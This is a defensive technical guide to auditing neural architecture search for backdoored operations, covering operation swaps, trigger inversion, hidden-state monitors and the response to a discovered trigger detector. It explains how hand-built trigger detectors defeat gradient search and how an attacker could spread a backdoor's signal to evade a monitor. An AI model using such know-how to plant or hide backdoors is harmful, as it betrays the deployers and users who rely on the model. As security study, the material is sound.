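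An auditor should be able to rerun a search with the same files and seed and get the same network. If the network differs, the program may contain uncontrolled randomness, as the DARTS code did, or someone may have changed a file. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 published methods and found that nobody could reproduce any of them exactly, because none came with its random seeds. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends recording the seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation over several of them. It adds that reproducing a published result sometimes took several runs of the same code.

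Suppose the winning architectures average 4.32% error with the contributed operation and 4.35% without it. That gap is too small to matter, so the operation is probably not doing serious damage. If the error with the operation were a percentage point higher, the team should drop it without trying to determine whether its author was malicious or careless. The team can learn little about a dormant component from either result.

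### Replacing the operation in the winning network

Next, the team lists every contributed operation in the network it plans to use. The list should come from the computational graph, because one block's code can call another and the search configuration may not show it. For each operation, the team adds to the inventory the layers where it appears and the data it receives there. If the chosen network uses the sixth operation at layers 1, 4 and 9, for example, layer 1 deserves the most attention because it receives the raw image, and a trigger detector works best on that input.

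The team then puts its own convolution in all three places and trains both versions from scratch, ten times each. When Li and Talwalkar trained the same network repeatedly, the standard deviation of its test accuracy was typically about 0.11 percentage points. With ten runs of each version, the team would probably notice a difference of about 0.14 percentage points, or 14 images in the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

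| Result | What it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted version is more accurate | The contributed operation does harm, deliberately or not | Use the trusted version |
| No measurable difference | The contributed operation adds nothing measurable, but it could still contain a trigger | Use the trusted version |
| The contributed version is more accurate | The operation does something useful, and it could still contain a trigger | Rewrite it from its published description and test again |

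If the team's rewritten operation recovers the lost accuracy, the team can use the rewritten version. If it doesn't, the original code may be doing something its description leaves out, and a reviewer should find out what it is.

The team can also make a stricter comparison by fixing every random choice and training each version once. If the two operations perform the same arithmetic in the same order, the trained weights should match bit for bit. A match is strong evidence that the operations behave identically on the training images, but it is no evidence about what happens when the trigger appears, because a layer with a perfect trigger detector would also pass this test.

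Suppose the two versions average 4.30% and 4.31% error. The team still doesn't know whether the contributed operation is malicious, but it can deploy the network with its own convolution instead and lose no measurable accuracy.

### Trying to reconstruct a trigger

Sometimes a team has to keep a contributed operation because nothing else performs as well. It can then test the finished model for a trigger, although this is a much weaker safeguard than removing the operation.

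Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, is the method behind NeuralCleanse, which missed the EVAS attack when Pang and colleagues tried it. For each class, the program starts with an arbitrary patch on ordinary images and uses gradients to change it, trying to minimise

average error in reaching the chosen class + λ × size of the patch

where λ sets how strongly the program prefers small patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch may be a trigger.

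Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe several years of competitive testing in a US intelligence research programme. They call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights, the main alternative, was faster but worked best on small models with reference sets for comparison. The programme also found that ordinary training can leave weaknesses that attackers can exploit like planted triggers, so reconstructing a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

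TrojAI studied backdoors in learned weights. Reese and colleagues left out architectural backdoors because a buyer can find them more easily, by comparing a model's structure with the published design and asking about any differences. Childress and colleagues say in their survey that the programme's fifteenth round tested structural backdoors, but the first-hand final report contradicts this. The programme's results therefore don't show how well trigger inversion works on a dormant component.

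Comparing structures is also harder for a network found by a search, because it has no published original. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that searched networks are already so irregular that a backdoor in one would be much harder to spot by eye. The team in the example can still check that each of the 12 layers matches one of the six listed operations and that the graph contains nothing else. This check would reveal logic that someone added after the search, but not logic inside the sixth operation.

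Gradients are often useless against a hand-built detector, such as the branch in the interval-bounds example:

10 × max(0, p − q − 0.9)

If pixel p is 0.6 and its neighbour q is 0.4, the branch gives 0. Raising p to 0.61 still gives 0, so the gradient is zero and the program can't use it to find the pattern. A real detector can require many pixels to match at once, and the program would have to find that combination by chance. A detector that responds weakly to ordinary images is easier to find, because the program then has a gradient to follow.

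If the team has found a suspicious branch, it can test what the branch does without knowing the trigger. The team replaces the branch's output with values from the range the branch can produce, here 0 to 1, and measures the network's accuracy on ordinary images. If accuracy collapses at some value, the branch can override the rest of the network, and the team should remove it.

### Monitoring the model in use

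A runtime monitor checks inputs as they arrive, so it can detect a trigger that nobody guessed beforehand. Briglia and colleagues built one to detect their backdoor in models that handle images and text. The monitor examines the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

In these models, neighbouring layers usually have similar hidden states. The backdoor adds a fixed shift at one layer, which can disturb the normal progression. The monitor measures the similarity of two hidden states a and b with the cosine

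cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For BLIP, this produced 12 numbers per input. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers took three such measurements at each of 36 steps between layers, or 108 in total.

The defender then trains an isolation forest, a standard program for finding unusual data, on these numbers from clean inputs. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a suspicious score to any input that only a few splits separate from the rest. The defender needs no examples of the trigger. Briglia and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using clean inputs held out from training.

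| Task and model | Triggered inputs detected | False alarms on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image retrieval, BLIP | 92.4% (1,386 of 1,500) | 9.93% |
| Forced refusal to answer, Qwen3-VL | 100% (500 of 500) | 2.6% |

The method also traced the alarms back to parts of the input. On Qwen3-VL, it identified the trigger word, "image" or "images", as the main cause for 499 of the 500 triggered inputs, and removing the word cleared the alarm for 491. On BLIP, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". The method found the word containing that letter 94.0% of the time, and removing or correcting the word cleared the alarm 87.8% of the time.

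The results are good, but an unusual letter could disturb the hidden states of a clean model too. Running the same inputs through a clean copy would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor. Briglia and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the monitor could spread the shift over several layers to make it less visible.

A bigger problem in everyday use is that triggered inputs are likely to be rare. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the monitor at the BLIP setting would raise about 993 false alarms on the other 9,999 (9,999 × 0.0993) and have a 92.4% chance of catching the triggered one. That is about 1,075 false alarms for each real detection, compared with about 260 at the Qwen3-VL setting.

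For half of its alarms to be real, the BLIP monitor would have to keep its detection rate and raise false alarms on only about one in 10,800 clean inputs. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 32,000 clean inputs in a row without an alarm.

The same monitor is far more useful in an investigation. If users have complained about a set of results and one in ten of the inputs behind them contains a trigger, about half of the alarms at the BLIP setting would be real. Tracing the cause of each alarm also helps, because false alarms should have varied causes while those from a trigger share the same one.

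None of these figures apply directly to the team's image classifier. The monitor compares hidden states of the same size, but pooling in an image network can change the size from one layer to the next. The team would have to choose other measurements, such as the average value and the share of zeros at each layer, and measure their false-alarm rate on its own images.

Adding slight random noise to each image is an extra defence that takes little compute. Suppose a trigger needs nine pixels with exact brightness values, and the software randomly raises, lowers or keeps each value by one step with equal chances. The trigger then has a 1 in 19,683 (3⁹) chance of surviving. The noise would barely affect a detector that accepts a wide range of values, and Childress and colleagues make the same point about randomisation in general.

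Their survey also suggests testing with canaries, which are inputs designed to resemble likely triggers. A canary that sets off hidden behaviour confirms the problem directly, but whoever designs it has to guess the trigger closely enough.

A monitor that examines each input separately can also miss attacks when a server processes several users' images together. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes attacks that can change a victim's result even when the victim's own input is ordinary. The team can rerun a sample of requests one at a time and investigate any result that changes by more than rounding would explain.

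### A written verdict

The verdict should state what the team examined, how large a problem its tests could have detected, and what it decided. In the example, with the illustrative results above, it could read:

> We examined the contributed convolution block, in the version whose hash is in the inventory, and a 12-layer network that uses it at layers 1, 4 and 9. We found no sign of sabotage. Five searches with the block gave an average error of 4.32%, and five with our own convolution in its place gave 4.35%. We would probably have noticed an accuracy loss of a quarter of a percentage point. No search produced invalid numbers. We cannot rule out a hidden trigger, because we compared the two only on ordinary images, and the block at layer 1 receives the raw image, where it could detect a trigger. We will deploy the network with our own convolution in all three layers, which has an average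 error of 4.31%, compared with 4.30% for the original network. We have removed the contributed block from the search space. This verdict doesn't cover other versions of the package, and we still have to check the compiled network before release.

The verdict includes enough detail for a later reader to repeat the tests. It contains no claim that the contributed block is safe and no accusation against its author.

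### Responding to a find

Suppose three months later a researcher finds a trigger detector in the version the team examined. The new network is unaffected, but an older classifier that the team still runs contains the same block.

Before deleting anything, the team should save the package, the trained model, the logs and their hashes on an isolated machine. It can then replace the block in the running classifier with a trusted convolution that has the same learned weights, without waiting for a new classifier. The block behaves like a convolution on ordinary images, so the outputs for those images should stay the same. If accuracy falls after the swap, the block was also doing something else, and the team should take the classifier out of service.

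The team also needs to check that the trigger no longer works. If it still succeeds, even only 40% of the time, Childress and colleagues think other hidden branches probably remain, and they advise the team to keep searching for them and removing them. They consider retraining on correctly labelled triggered images a poor substitute for removal. After the repair, the team should export the model again with a compiler it trusts, since a tampered compiler could put the branch back.

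The swap is only a temporary repair. The team should remove the operation from the search space and set aside the same contributor's other operations until someone has reviewed them. It should also discard any shared weights that the search trained with the operation. Those weights may have adapted to the operation's output, and the search used them to evaluate candidate networks. Another project that starts from the old supernet would inherit any such adaptation.

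The team then needs to run a new search without the operation and train a new network from scratch. In the example, the audit already included five such searches. If their records are complete and nothing else in them is suspect, the team can use the best of the resulting networks instead.

A good inventory makes it easier to trace earlier models. The team should search for the file's hash and for every other version of the package that contains the detector, because the operation may have a different name in another project. The search should include models retrained on new data, compiled versions, and copies already installed on customers' devices.

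The team can check whether anyone used the trigger by running stored inputs through both the old classifier and the repaired copy, which has the same weights. The two should agree, apart from rounding, unless the detector fires. This test should produce far fewer false alarms than a hidden-state monitor because it compares each answer with the same network's answer without the detector. If the classifier screens uploaded pictures, the disagreements also show which banned pictures may have got through.

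Finally, the team should notify the library's maintainers privately, giving them the affected version, the file's hash, the location of the detector and an input that sets it off. If a maintainer may have planted the detector, the team should notify the package index instead. Other users need to know quickly which versions to remove, but the working trigger should stay private until they have had time to replace those versions.
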